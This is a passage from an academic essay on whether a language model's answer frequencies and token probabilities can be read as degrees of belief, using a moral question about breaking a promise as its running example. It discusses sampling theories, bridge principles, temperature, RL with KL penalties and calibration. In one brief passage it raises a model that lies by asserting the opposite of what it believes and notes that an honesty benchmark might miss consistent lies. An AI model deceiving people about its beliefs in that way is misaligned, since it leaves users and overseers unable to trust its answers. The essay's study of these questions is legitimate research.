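The amount of variation is more informative. If someone judges a probability p by the share of N samples in which the event occurs, her repeated judgments will have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. With five samples, the standard deviation is about 0.20 when p is 0.7 and about 0.10 when p is 0.95. Random slips would produce about the same variation across most of the scale. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed existing and new data and found that judgments vary most near the middle of the scale, as expected if people use a small number of samples. This is in tension with a suggestion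 by Vul and colleagues that people use many more samples when they judge how likely something is than when they choose an answer.

Sundh and colleagues' results support a theory called the *Bayesian sampler*, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed to explain the probabilities that people state. Someone at a village fair who remembers one throw at a coconut, and remembers that it succeeded, would be rash to conclude that every throw succeeds. The Bayesian sampler therefore adjusts the count of samples with a general prior expectation about probabilities. If k of N samples are successes, the estimate is

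(k + b) / (N + 2b)

where b sets the strength of the adjustment. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. The same averages would result if people simply misread some of their samples, as a rival theory holds, but the pattern of variation that Sundh and colleagues found favours the Bayesian adjustment.

The woman's sampling propensity is 0.7, but if she draws five samples and b is 1, she says yes 84 per cent of the time and the probability she states averages (3.5 + 1)/7 = 0.64.

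Higher stakes seem to bring people closer to maximising. Across 25 matching experiments, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81) between the stakes and the number of samples they estimated participants were using. They measured the stakes by how much more a participant could expect to earn by maximising than by matching. The experiments differed in many other ways, so stakes may not be the whole cause. But if the sampling theory is right, raising the stakes can change an answer frequency without changing the credence. Telling someone that a hospital will write their answer into its rules might raise their yeses from 70 to 84 per cent simply because they think for longer.

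### Other explanations of matching

Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from the *Luce choice rule* rather than observing it. Under this rule, the odds of choosing an answer are the odds that it is correct, raised to a power L. A credence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. With L = 1, a person with that credence says yes 70 per cent of the time. With L = 2, the odds become 49 to 9, and she says yes about 84 per cent of the time, almost as often as someone who follows the majority of five samples. The rule is a form of *softmax*, in which a person works out the probabilities fully and then chooses with some randomness. So the link with stakes could equally mean that people choose less randomly when more depends on the answer.

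Icard describes a choice that would separate the two explanations. Suppose someone thinks rain and no rain equally likely and cares only about money. She can choose 99 cents for certain, a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, or a ticket that pays $2 if it doesn't. In any set of samples, at least half show rain or at least half show no rain, so one of the tickets always averages $1 or more per sample. Someone who decides by sampling therefore never takes the 99 cents. Under a softmax rule with L = 1, she would take the 99 cents nearly one time in three.

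Icard thinks softmax is a poor account of what brains actually do, because they would first have to calculate the probabilities perfectly. This objection doesn't apply to language models, which do calculate their probabilities before each draw. A model's one-word answers follow a softmax rule by construction, with temperature corresponding to 1/L. But following this rule doesn't make the model's scores a measure of how likely it is that breaking the promise is wrong.

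Matching in a group can also come from differences between its members. If 70 people always say yes and 30 always say no, the group matches although nobody answers at random. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei make a similar point about people's predictions of everyday quantities such as lifespans. The predictions fit the real statistics closely, but only when averaged over many people, each of whom may know just a few cases. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess prices several times, one person's guesses varied much less than guesses from different people. The researchers suspect that people reuse their earlier samples, but fixed personal biases would also fit the data.

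Runs of a language model avoid some of these problems, because every run uses the same weights and has no record of the others. They also avoid learning effects. *Exploration and recency* attributes human matching mainly to people's willingness to try the less rewarding option and their emphasis on recent outcomes, but the promise question has no rewards or earlier trials.

### When samples misrepresent what a person thinks

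A hiker who meets a snake may know that poisonous snakes are rare in the area, yet her first thought is that this one might be dangerous. Falk Lieder and colleagues explain such thoughts by *utility-weighted sampling*, in which the mind samples extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants so that it doesn't overlook them. They estimate that a driver deciding whether to text would need 700 million samples to have an even chance of thinking of a disaster if she sampled outcomes at their real frequencies. With utility-weighted sampling, a single sample would be a disaster more than 99 per cent of the time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that this bias may be a rational use of limited time.

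It is hard for Icard to say whether the hiker's inflated tendency to imagine a dangerous snake is still her credence that the snake is dangerous. He leans towards saying it is, because the tendency guides her behaviour, as condition C requires. But it conflicts with the opinion she would give on reflection, which is at least as plausibly her point of view.

Moral judgment could have the same bias. Suppose the woman's considered credence that staying is wrong is 0.4, but the thought of a serious betrayal gives "wrong" 3.5 times its proper weight when she samples. "Wrong" then makes up 1.4/(1.4 + 0.6) = 70 per cent of her samples. If she bases each answer on a single sample and doesn't correct for the bias, she will say yes as often as someone with a credence of 0.7 who samples without bias.

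### Are moral verdicts sampled?

Icard accepts that many judgments don't come from sampling. When people see a die with five red sides and one green side and have to guess the next roll, they say red. If they drew one sample per guess, they would say green one time in six, and if they drew three and went with the majority, they would still say green about 2 times in 27. Icard also discusses the open question in computer science of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He finds it very likely that P and NP differ, but he bases this on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not on being able to imagine more scenarios in which they differ than in which they are equal.

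None of Icard's examples is a moral verdict, and the experiments he cites concern things like vision, language, categories and estimates of quantities. He expects sampling, very roughly, where a problem is difficult but not too difficult and the person has a rich intuitive model of the subject. Some moral questions fit that description. If the woman doesn't know how badly the stranger needs her, she can imagine him stranded in the cold in one case and already talking to a garage in the next. The share of cases in which she judges staying to be wrong would then work like the share of rooms with a chair. But she would be sampling facts and applying a settled moral view to each.

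The woman's original uncertainty is about principle rather than the facts, so it is more like uncertainty about P versus NP. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, like mathematical truths, could not have been otherwise. If so, the promise can't outweigh the stranger's trouble in one possible situation but not in another that is otherwise identical, and she can't estimate her credence by imagining how often each occurs. She presumably relies on arguments, people whose judgment she trusts, and how well the principle fits her other convictions. Nothing in this suggests that her verdict would change from one occasion to the next.

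She might still sample in a looser sense, if different considerations came to mind each time, as they did in the hiring decisions that Macar and colleagues studied. But how easily a consideration comes to mind is a poor measure of its weight. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people judged words ending in "ing" to be more common than words with "n" as the second-last letter, although every "ing" word has "n" in that position. Words ending in "ing" are easier to recall. A question that mentions the friend before the stranger might likewise bring more thoughts of the friend to mind. The sampling theory therefore has the least support where a credence is moral in the strict sense and the facts are not in doubt.

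### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, a well-known procedure that William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, makes choice frequencies equal credences by design. It chooses repeatedly between options when the better one is unknown. Suppose a clinic has two treatments, X and Y, and its evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that X is better. For each new patient, the procedure draws one hypothesis about how well the treatments work and picks the treatment that would be better if that hypothesis were true. Each hypothesis's chance of being drawn equals its current probability, so X goes to about 70 per cent of patients. This is Icard's Decision Rule B with a single sample. As results come in, the shares change with the credences, so if X really is better, nearly every new patient eventually receives it.

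If we knew that a system used Thompson sampling, we could infer its credences from its choices. But Thompson sampling varies a system's choices so that it can learn from the results, and a model that answers the promise question 100 times in separate runs learns nothing from any of them. Thompson sampling doesn't justify ordinary matching either. Once a system using it has established that a ball appears on the left 70 per cent of the time, the system chooses left on every trial, because no doubt remains about which choice is better.

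### Working back from the frequency to the credence

Suppose someone answers yes 70 per cent of the time. If she reports a single sample each time, her credence is 0.7. If she follows the majority of three samples, it is about 0.64, and with five samples it is about 0.61. Under a softmax rule with L = 2, it is about 0.60. She could also be a maximiser whose credence is above one half on 70 per cent of occasions and below it on the rest. We can infer her credence from her answer frequency only if we know which rule relates the two.

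Sampling in a language model also happens at a different stage than in Icard's account. Icard's propensity belongs to a process inside the agent that supplies samples for the agent to use in reaching an answer, whereas an answer frequency is a property of the outputs. When a model answers in one word, the only random draw selects the word after the network has finished its calculation for it, so the model has no set of samples to use in reaching its answer.

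A reasoning trace comes closer to what Icard describes, because a random choice early in the trace can affect the conclusion. If each trace contained one imagined case of breaking the promise and the model answered accordingly, a frequency of 70 per cent would mean that the model had a propensity of 0.7 to generate cases in which breaking the promise is wrong. If each trace contained five cases and the model followed the majority, the same frequency would mean a propensity of about 0.61. To tell which propensity the model had, an experimenter would have to count the cases in the traces and check that changing them changes the answer.

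## Can a degree of belief be calculated from a model's word probabilities?

Researchers who can read a model's probabilities directly don't have to count answers. But these are probabilities of tokens, so researchers also need a *bridge principle*, a rule for converting token probabilities into credences in propositions.

Suppose the promise question no longer requires a yes-or-no answer, and the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.42, "Certainly" with 0.07, "No" with 0.21 and "It depends" with 0.30.

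### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street discuss three principles, each of which fixes a fault in the one before. The *simple* principle equates the model's credence that breaking the promise is wrong with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.42. But "Certainly" also affirms the claim, so this principle can make a model seem doubtful merely because it divides its probability among many ways of agreeing.

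The *additive* principle therefore adds the probabilities of all the answers that mean yes, giving 0.42 + 0.07 = 0.49. If we treated "No" in the same way, the credence that breaking the promise is not wrong would be 0.21, and the two credences would add up to 0.70 rather than 1. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because models always give a little probability to words that neither affirm nor deny the claim, such as Keeling and Street's examples, "triangle" and "Basingstoke".

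The *normalised* principle divides the probability of affirming by the probability of either affirming or denying:

credence = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.21) = 0.70

This matches the figure from the original 100 runs, but it leaves out the 0.30 probability of "It depends". A model that affirmed with probability 0.007, denied with probability 0.003 and said "It depends" the other 99 per cent of the time would also get a credence of 0.70. Normalising amounts to assuming that the "It depends" answers would also split 70–30 if the model had to choose, since 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.70. This is a substantial assumption for "It depends", though it is harmless for "triangle".

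### The Minimal Assent Connection

Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, a paper they revised in November 2025, defend the same formula as an account of what credence is for a language model. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. A model *minimally assents* to a proposition p if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" To turn this into a number, they collect all the *assent sequences*, which include "sure", "yeah" and longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more", and all the *dissent sequences*, such as "no" and "never". Then

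as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all assent sequences s

ds(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all dissent sequences s

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Experimenters could force the model to answer yes or no. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to build this into the definition, because it changes either the model or the prompt, so the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands. As a practical shortcut, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.42/0.63 = 0.67 with our numbers. They leave it to experimenters to test how close this comes for a given model.

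The account leaves out evasions, such as a reply that an AI cannot address such issues, and answers that comment on the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that p" or "It is doubtful". Although "I am quite sure that p" plainly expresses agreement, it is left out because people should say they are certain only if their credence is high, and we can check whether a model meets this standard only if we measure its credence without using such remarks. Hofweber and colleagues suggest reading the sentence as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half is assent. "Certainly" is a borderline case. The credence is 0.70 if we count it as an emphatic yes and 0.67 if we leave it out as a report of certainty.

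The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. The credence that breaking the promise is *not* wrong comes from a separate question, so the two credences need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think that rationality requires coherence, but that a model can have credences without it. They support the requirement with an argument that James Joyce published in 1998. The argument uses the *Brier score* to measure inaccuracy. This is the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in "wrong" and 0.5 in "not wrong". Its score is 0.34 if the act is wrong and 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth either way. Joyce showed that whenever credences break the probability rules, some other credences are closer to the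 truth whether or not the act is wrong. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence one of the conditions for attributing beliefs to a model at all.

Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to *revealed belief*, the belief that shows in answers to questions. Their account would give the wrong credence for a model that lies by asserting the opposite of what it believes. They are unsure whether we can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions and treats those as the model's belief. This method can detect some lies, but it would presumably miss those of a model that lied consistently.

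### Does a belief have to aim at the truth?

The formula gives a number for any model, but the number is a degree of belief only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states can represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. They start from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs but not for imagination. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without any defect, but if he believes it, the belief is defective just because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

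The internal states of a base model have a different standard, because pretraining shapes them only to predict text. The model may well develop an internal picture of the world that helps it do this, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the model would be doing what it is supposed to do by using that one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models don't generally have beliefs. Post-training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might have the same effect. So might training text that developers choose because it is true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

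Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar view of post-training while asking what could make a model's words refer to things in the world. In their view, rewarding factual accuracy gives a model the function of producing true statements. It can have this function even if it often fails, just as a prey animal's alarm can represent predators although most alarms are false. They are more lenient about base models, suggesting that a prompt with a few worked examples may make truth the standard while the model responds to it. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, went further, arguing that models they had pretrained on specially designed synthetic text held coherent degrees of belief.

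Evidence also suggests that post-training leaves much of the relevant machinery unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of small Llama and Mistral models. In each version they looked for a "truthfulness direction", the average difference in internal activity between true statements and false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France." The directions were very similar, and the researchers could use one version's direction to intervene on the other. If belief depends on the causal role a state plays now, this similarity makes it hard to distinguish sharply between the two versions.

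Hofweber and colleagues can reply that two similar states may have different functions because of their histories. The drawback is that two models could then give the same answers, offer the same advice and draw the same conclusions while only one of them had beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account, where beliefs depend on dispositions, both models would believe the same things.

The argument from truth is weaker for moral beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe is true. Raters also follow norms besides truthfulness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière mention harmlessness and helpfulness. If post-training rewarded answers about promises mainly for being tactful or inoffensive, truth would not be the standard for the states behind those answers. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, such a model could have beliefs about cities but not about promises.

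### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street make three claims, about meaning, existence and evidence. The first is that researchers who say a model is 75 per cent confident generally mean it literally. They attribute to models confidence in claims about films and much else, so they are not just using shorthand for the probability of the next token. Many of them also say they want to build honest models, and they point out that a model could give well-calibrated figures just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if they think the model has a confidence of its own to be honest about, so they mean more than that they have extracted a useful number.

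The second claim is that models may well have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might best explain certain abilities, such as navigating a space that the model has encountered only in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain them too. A *probe*, a separate program like the one that read Othello-GPT's board, can also use a model's internal activity to classify statements as true or false with better-than-chance accuracy. Keeling and Street reply that a probe would also succeed if the activity reflected desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the activity reflects belief-like states, those states may not come in degrees.

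The third claim is that the usual ways of measuring a model's credences may be unreliable even if it has them. Answer counts have no known link to credences, and any number the model states is itself randomly sampled. Keeling and Street raise two further objections to calculating credences from word probabilities.

One difficulty concerns hedging words. The normalised principle leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the claim. But "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" express attitudes, so the reason for counting "Yes" is also a reason for counting them. It is unclear how to count them, because the probability that the model says "probably" is different from the degree of confidence that "probably" expresses. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has a probability of 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

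The other objection is that paraphrasing a question can change the calculated degree of belief. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask about the same proposition, but a model may give "Yes" a different probability after each. A principle that uses only one of these prompts is arbitrary, and Keeling and Street say it is at best unclear what a better principle would look like. Millière and Buckner, summarising their argument, call the bridging problem "intractable".

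### Can the assent account meet these objections?

The two papers use the formula for different purposes. Keeling and Street want evidence of a mental state that exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by the formula, so on their account there is no separate quantity for it to track. But the quantity they define may not work like a credence. They say that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up in the face of new evidence or a conflict with weaker beliefs. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so someone would have to test whether a model abandons claims with a figure of 0.95 less readily than claims with 0.70. Hofweber and colleagues also think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model, so the part of this test that involves new evidence is hard to describe in their terms.

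*Hedges.* The assent account can partly answer this objection by giving a good reason to keep remarks about confidence separate, but it also discards information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that a Qwen model answering factual questions from its own knowledge was right 79.9 per cent of the time when it called itself confident, 41.7 per cent when it wrote something like "likely", and 28.3 per cent when it was "not sure". If a model says "probably" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.09 and "no" with 0.01, the formula counts only "yes" and "no", so it calculates a credence of 0.90 from a tenth of the model's answers.

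We could instead count each "probably" as, say, 0.7 of a yes. A model that always said "probably" would then have a credence of 0.7, which seems right. But a model that said a flat yes in 70 per cent of runs and a flat no in the rest would get the same credence. A single weighted number therefore can't distinguish being unsure, as Joe is about his beer, from being confident of opposite things at different moments, as Ellen is.

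Always asking "Is it the case that p?" removes one source of variation, but p itself can still be worded as "It is wrong to break the promise" or "Breaking the promise is wrong". When a model's credences in two propositions, a claim and its negation, don't add up to 1, Hofweber and colleagues dismiss the mismatch as irrationality. They can't do that with a mismatch between paraphrases, because the formula then gives two credences in the same proposition and no way to choose between them. Averaging over many phrasings would produce a single figure, but Keeling and Street note that such a method would need its own justification.

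In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that a post-trained model's probability for an answer reflects how good it would be to give that answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. They call confusing the two a "category error". This applies the argument for maximising to the probabilities inside the model. A model that always predicts "heads" for a slightly biased coin need not have a high credence in heads.

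People's assent can also be a poor guide to their credences. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) describes a lottery in which Claire holds 500 tickets and 1,500 of her colleagues hold one each. If asked who will win, people would naturally say "I think Claire will win", although her probability of winning is only 1/4.

Wagner and Abend's point creates a dilemma for the assent account. A base model's probabilities estimate how text continues, and Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that by one sampling-based measure base models are well calibrated about the meanings of their answers, not just about individual tokens. But Hofweber and colleagues say that base models generally lack beliefs, and the post-training that might give a model beliefs also tends to concentrate its probability on the best answer. The formula may therefore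 work best for models that have no beliefs. A defender could say that post-trained models keep some of the original spread, but would then have to show that the remaining spread still follows the strength of belief.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability, because someone who aims at accuracy has no reason to exaggerate when asked how likely something is. They admit that these stated figures are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than figures from token probabilities. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* also cites a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni suggesting that the credences models report break basic rules of probability.

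### When "It depends" is the considered answer

"It depends" would be a strange reply to a question about who directed a film. In reply to the promise question, it may be the most thoughtful answer available. It can also mean several things, and the credence changes with the meaning:

| What "It depends" expresses | What to do with its 0.30 | Resulting credence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to take a position | Leave it out | 0.70 |
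| Denial that breaking the promise is always wrong | Count it as "No" | 0.49 |
| Agreement that it is sometimes wrong | Count it as "Yes" | 0.79 |
| Being evenly torn | Count half as "Yes" | 0.64 |

The second and third rows concern different propositions, that breaking such a promise is always wrong and that it is sometimes wrong. The question could be about either one, so we have to choose between them before we can calculate the model's credence. Forcing a yes or no only hides this ambiguity. Each of the 30 runs would have to become a yes or a no, so the number of yeses in 100 runs could be anything from about 49 to 79.

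Hofweber and colleagues allow that what counts as assent or dissent might vary with the proposition, but they doubt that there are plausible cases. Moral generalisations seem to be a plausible case. For example, "It depends" is a way of answering no when the question is whether it is *always* wrong to break a promise to help a stranger.

Leaving out "It depends" is defensible when that answer is a refusal, because a refusal is no evidence of how strongly the model believes either of the other answers. But it is hard to defend when the model reaches "It depends" by weighing the case. If that happens mainly in runs where the model considers both the friend's trust and the stranger's trouble, the formula calculates the model's credence from the runs where it considers fewer of the relevant facts.

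An experimenter could find out what "It depends" means by asking the model what it depends on, then repeating the question with that detail filled in. Suppose the model then answers yes in every run where the stranger's need is trivial and no in every run where it is serious. "It depends" would have expressed a settled moral view about each case, and no single credence in the original sentence would describe that view well. If the model still answers "It depends" when it has all the relevant facts, it may be uncertain about moral principle or it may hold that neither answer is correct, and a further question could distinguish the two.

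Without such follow-up questions, the word probabilities support a range from 0.49 to 0.79 better than they support 0.70. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, also replace single probabilities with lower and upper ones, because they think a single distribution fails to separate ignorance from genuine ambiguity. But their ranges come from disagreement among several variants of a model, not from hedged answers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that goes from tokens to whole phrases and then to possible states of the world. In science, researchers can list the possible states in advance and check which one holds. For the promise question, they would first have to settle what "It depends" implies about whether the act is wrong.

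## How much of the variation comes from temperature and training?

The word probabilities in the promise example depend on temperature, a setting that the person running the model may be able to change. They also depend on how the developer trained the model, and some of that training rewards something other than accurate probabilities. Either temperature or training could explain the size of a 70/30 split.

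### What temperature changes

If x_k is the logit of token k, the softmax function gives that token the probability

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ e^(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model answers the promise question in one word, and at T = 1 it says yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. The two logits then differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. At other temperatures the odds of yes against no are e^(0.847/T), so the same logits produce very different counts:

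| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% |

"Yes" stays ahead in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. T determines how far ahead it is. An experimenter who knows the temperature can recover the original odds by raising the observed odds to the power T, but this takes many runs at low temperatures. At T = 0.1, "no" comes up only about once in 4,800 runs.

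Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of single tokens, but it can change which answer is more frequent when several tokens express the same answer. Suppose the model is asked whether breaking the promise is wrong, and gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "Certainly" 0.25. At T = 1 it agrees in 60 per cent of runs. At T = 0.25 it disagrees in 58 per cent, because a lower temperature favours the most likely token, "No". A bridge principle that adds up the frequencies of words with the same meaning can therefore give opposite majorities for the same logits at different temperatures.

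Top-k and top-p remove rare answers altogether, and no formula can recover the probability of an answer that never appears. In the version of the question where the model's probabilities are 0.42 for "Yes", 0.30 for "It depends", 0.21 for "No" and 0.07 for "Certainly", a top-k of 2 keeps only "Yes" and "It depends". Their probabilities rise to 0.58 and 0.42, and the model never answers "No", however many times it is run. A top-p of 0.9 removes only "Certainly". As Keeling and Street point out, a top-p close to 0 all but guarantees consistent answers, so consistency can reflect the sampling method more than the model.

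### Does temperature belong to the believer?

Keeling and Street hesitate to treat answer frequencies as credences partly because temperature changes the frequencies. Two people could ask the same model the promise question at the same moment and get yes 89 per cent of the time at T = 0.4 and 60 per cent of the time at T = 2. The model can't have both credences at once, and nothing about promises explains the difference.

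They reply that T = 1 is not arbitrary, because training usually adjusts the weights to correct errors in probabilities calculated at that setting. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) similarly observes that developers typically use the temperature parameter when running a model, not when training it. Leaving T out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1.

The details of pretraining strengthen this reply. The penalty for each prediction, called the *log loss*, is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If 70 per cent of the texts that reach a certain point continue with "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average penalty of

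−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If 70% of the training examples give one answer and the model assigns that answer probability q, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.611. It rises to 0.672 at q = 0.84 and to 0.632 at q = 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model's probability at T = 1 towards the true proportion. T = 1 is special only because it is the temperature used in training. If developers had used T = 2 throughout training, the network would have learned logits twice as far apart, and T = 2 would be the setting that reproduces the proportion.

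*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares a model's sampled choices between products with the probabilities behind those choices. At a temperature of 1, the two methods gave nearly the same average market share for Pampers nappies over 1,000 runs. At lower temperatures, the sampled choices over-represented the leading brand. The paper calls the underlying probabilities "model belief", but the agreement at a temperature of 1 shows only that two ways of measuring the same output policy give matching results.

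If T = 1 is the faithful setting, we could treat other temperatures as conditions that interfere with expressing a belief, like the excusing conditions in Schwitzgebel's account. A count of 89 at T = 0.4 would then not be evidence against a credence of 0.7, just as Joe's silence about his beer is not evidence that he doubts he has any if he is keeping quiet to avoid sharing it.

One objection is that a network has a disposition to say yes only when combined with a method of choosing tokens, and every such method needs a setting. If the believer is the whole system that people talk to, a system fixed at T = 0.4 is more strongly disposed to condemn promise-breaking than one fixed at T = 1, and it is not obvious why only one of them should count as undisturbed.

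For one-word answers, the first view, that temperature is a mere circumstance, seems better. Temperature acts after the network finishes its calculation, so changing it does not affect anything inside the network. It sharpens or flattens the answers to all questions by the same rule. Someone who answers questions about football, taxes and promises more firmly after two glasses of wine has become bolder without learning anything about promises. When a model writes a reasoning trace, however, each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next one. Temperature then affects which considerations appear in the trace, so it is harder to call it a mere circumstance.

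Some services now fix the temperature, as Google does for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Users of such a service can't distort the answer frequencies by changing the temperature, but the company's setting may distort them just as much. If the company doesn't publish that setting, outsiders can't convert the frequencies to what they would be at T = 1.

Answers can also vary when the temperature is 0. Processors round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, so identical prompts sometimes yield slightly different logits. The difference matters little for a one-word answer with a 70/30 split, since a change of 0.01 in the gap between the logits moves the probability of yes by only 0.2 percentage points. But it can decide a near tie at temperature 0, and in a long trace one changed word can change the text that follows.

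### What reinforcement learning rewards

The argument for T = 1 relies on the log loss. Post-training still uses this loss in *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called a *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

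Training a model only to maximize reward doesn't encourage it to give accurate probabilities. If "yes" has even a slightly higher reward than "no", the policy with the highest average reward always answers yes, just as a person who wants to be right should always give the more likely answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the model explored enough and the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

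Developers often counter the collapse with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over answers x drawn from the model in training, where π(x) is that model's probability for the answer and π₀(x) is the base model's. It is 0 when the two models agree completely. Training then aims to maximise

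average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the answer's reward. For a yes-or-no question, this means

odds of yes after training = odds of yes before training × e^(reward gap/β)

Suppose the base model is evenly split on the promise question, and "yes" earns 0.085 more reward than "no". If the training constant β is 0.1, the odds of "yes" become e^0.85 = 2.34, which is a 70/30 split. If β is 0.05, they become e^1.7 = 5.47, or about 85/15. The split depends on the reward difference and β, while the evidence and arguments about promises are the same in both cases.

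The same 70/30 split can also come from quite different base models:

| Base model (yes/no) | Reward for yes minus reward for no | Trained model, β = 0.1 | Trained model, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| 50/50 | 0.085 | 70/30 | 85/15 |
| 90/10 | −0.135 | 70/30 | 38/62 |

In the top row, the reward favours neither answer, so training preserves the base model's proportions whatever β is. In the bottom row, halving β turns a majority for yes into a majority for no. Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature because it scales the reward in the formula. But the sampling temperature rescales the whole gap between two tokens, so it preserves their order, while β rescales only the part of the gap that comes from the reward.

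Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the base model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated probabilities. A defender of the epistemic reading might welcome this interpretation, because a rational believer should arrive at a credence by updating on evidence. But the update raises the probability of answers that score well, and a high score for "yes" is evidence that breaking the promise is wrong only if the reward tracks wrongness. Even then, the weight of this evidence depends on β, which a developer may choose simply to keep the model's writing fluent and varied.

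Even a weak preference among raters can produce the reward. Developers commonly fit a scoring system to people's comparisons of answers so that, when two answers' scores differ by d, raters prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A difference of 0.085 therefore means that raters prefer "yes" in 52 per cent of comparisons. Training at β = 0.1 would turn this near tie into a 70/30 split in the model's answers.

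These calculations assume that training reaches its optimum, which may not happen in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping early, before the model has drifted too far. Stopping early also limits the drift, but according to the paper, the exact formula probably doesn't hold in that case.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a reasoning model with a β of 0.001 and replacing the reference model, which serves as the base model in the penalty, every 400 steps. These replacements let the drift accumulate. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at β = 0.1 would turn an even split into 85/15, as one round at β = 0.05 does. At β = 0.001, an even base would end at 70/30 only if the rewards for yes and no differed by less than 0.001. For tasks without a reliable reward, though, the developers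 relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Moral questions are presumably among these tasks, so a visible split on the promise question could mean that the rewards were almost equal or that training stopped long before the optimum.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its chance of being right, lets us check these ideas on questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares calibration before and after post-training on part of a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The pretrained model was generally well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

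Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should have this effect even for answers that are several words long. Suppose a model is right only 60 per cent of the time on questions where 70 per cent of its samples agree. It could reduce its log loss by giving slightly less probability to its most common answer on those questions. If the adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. The adjustment requires the model to predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed.

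They tested the explanation in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, sampling 50 answers to each question at T = 1. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. Three versions of one Mistral model help locate the cause. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

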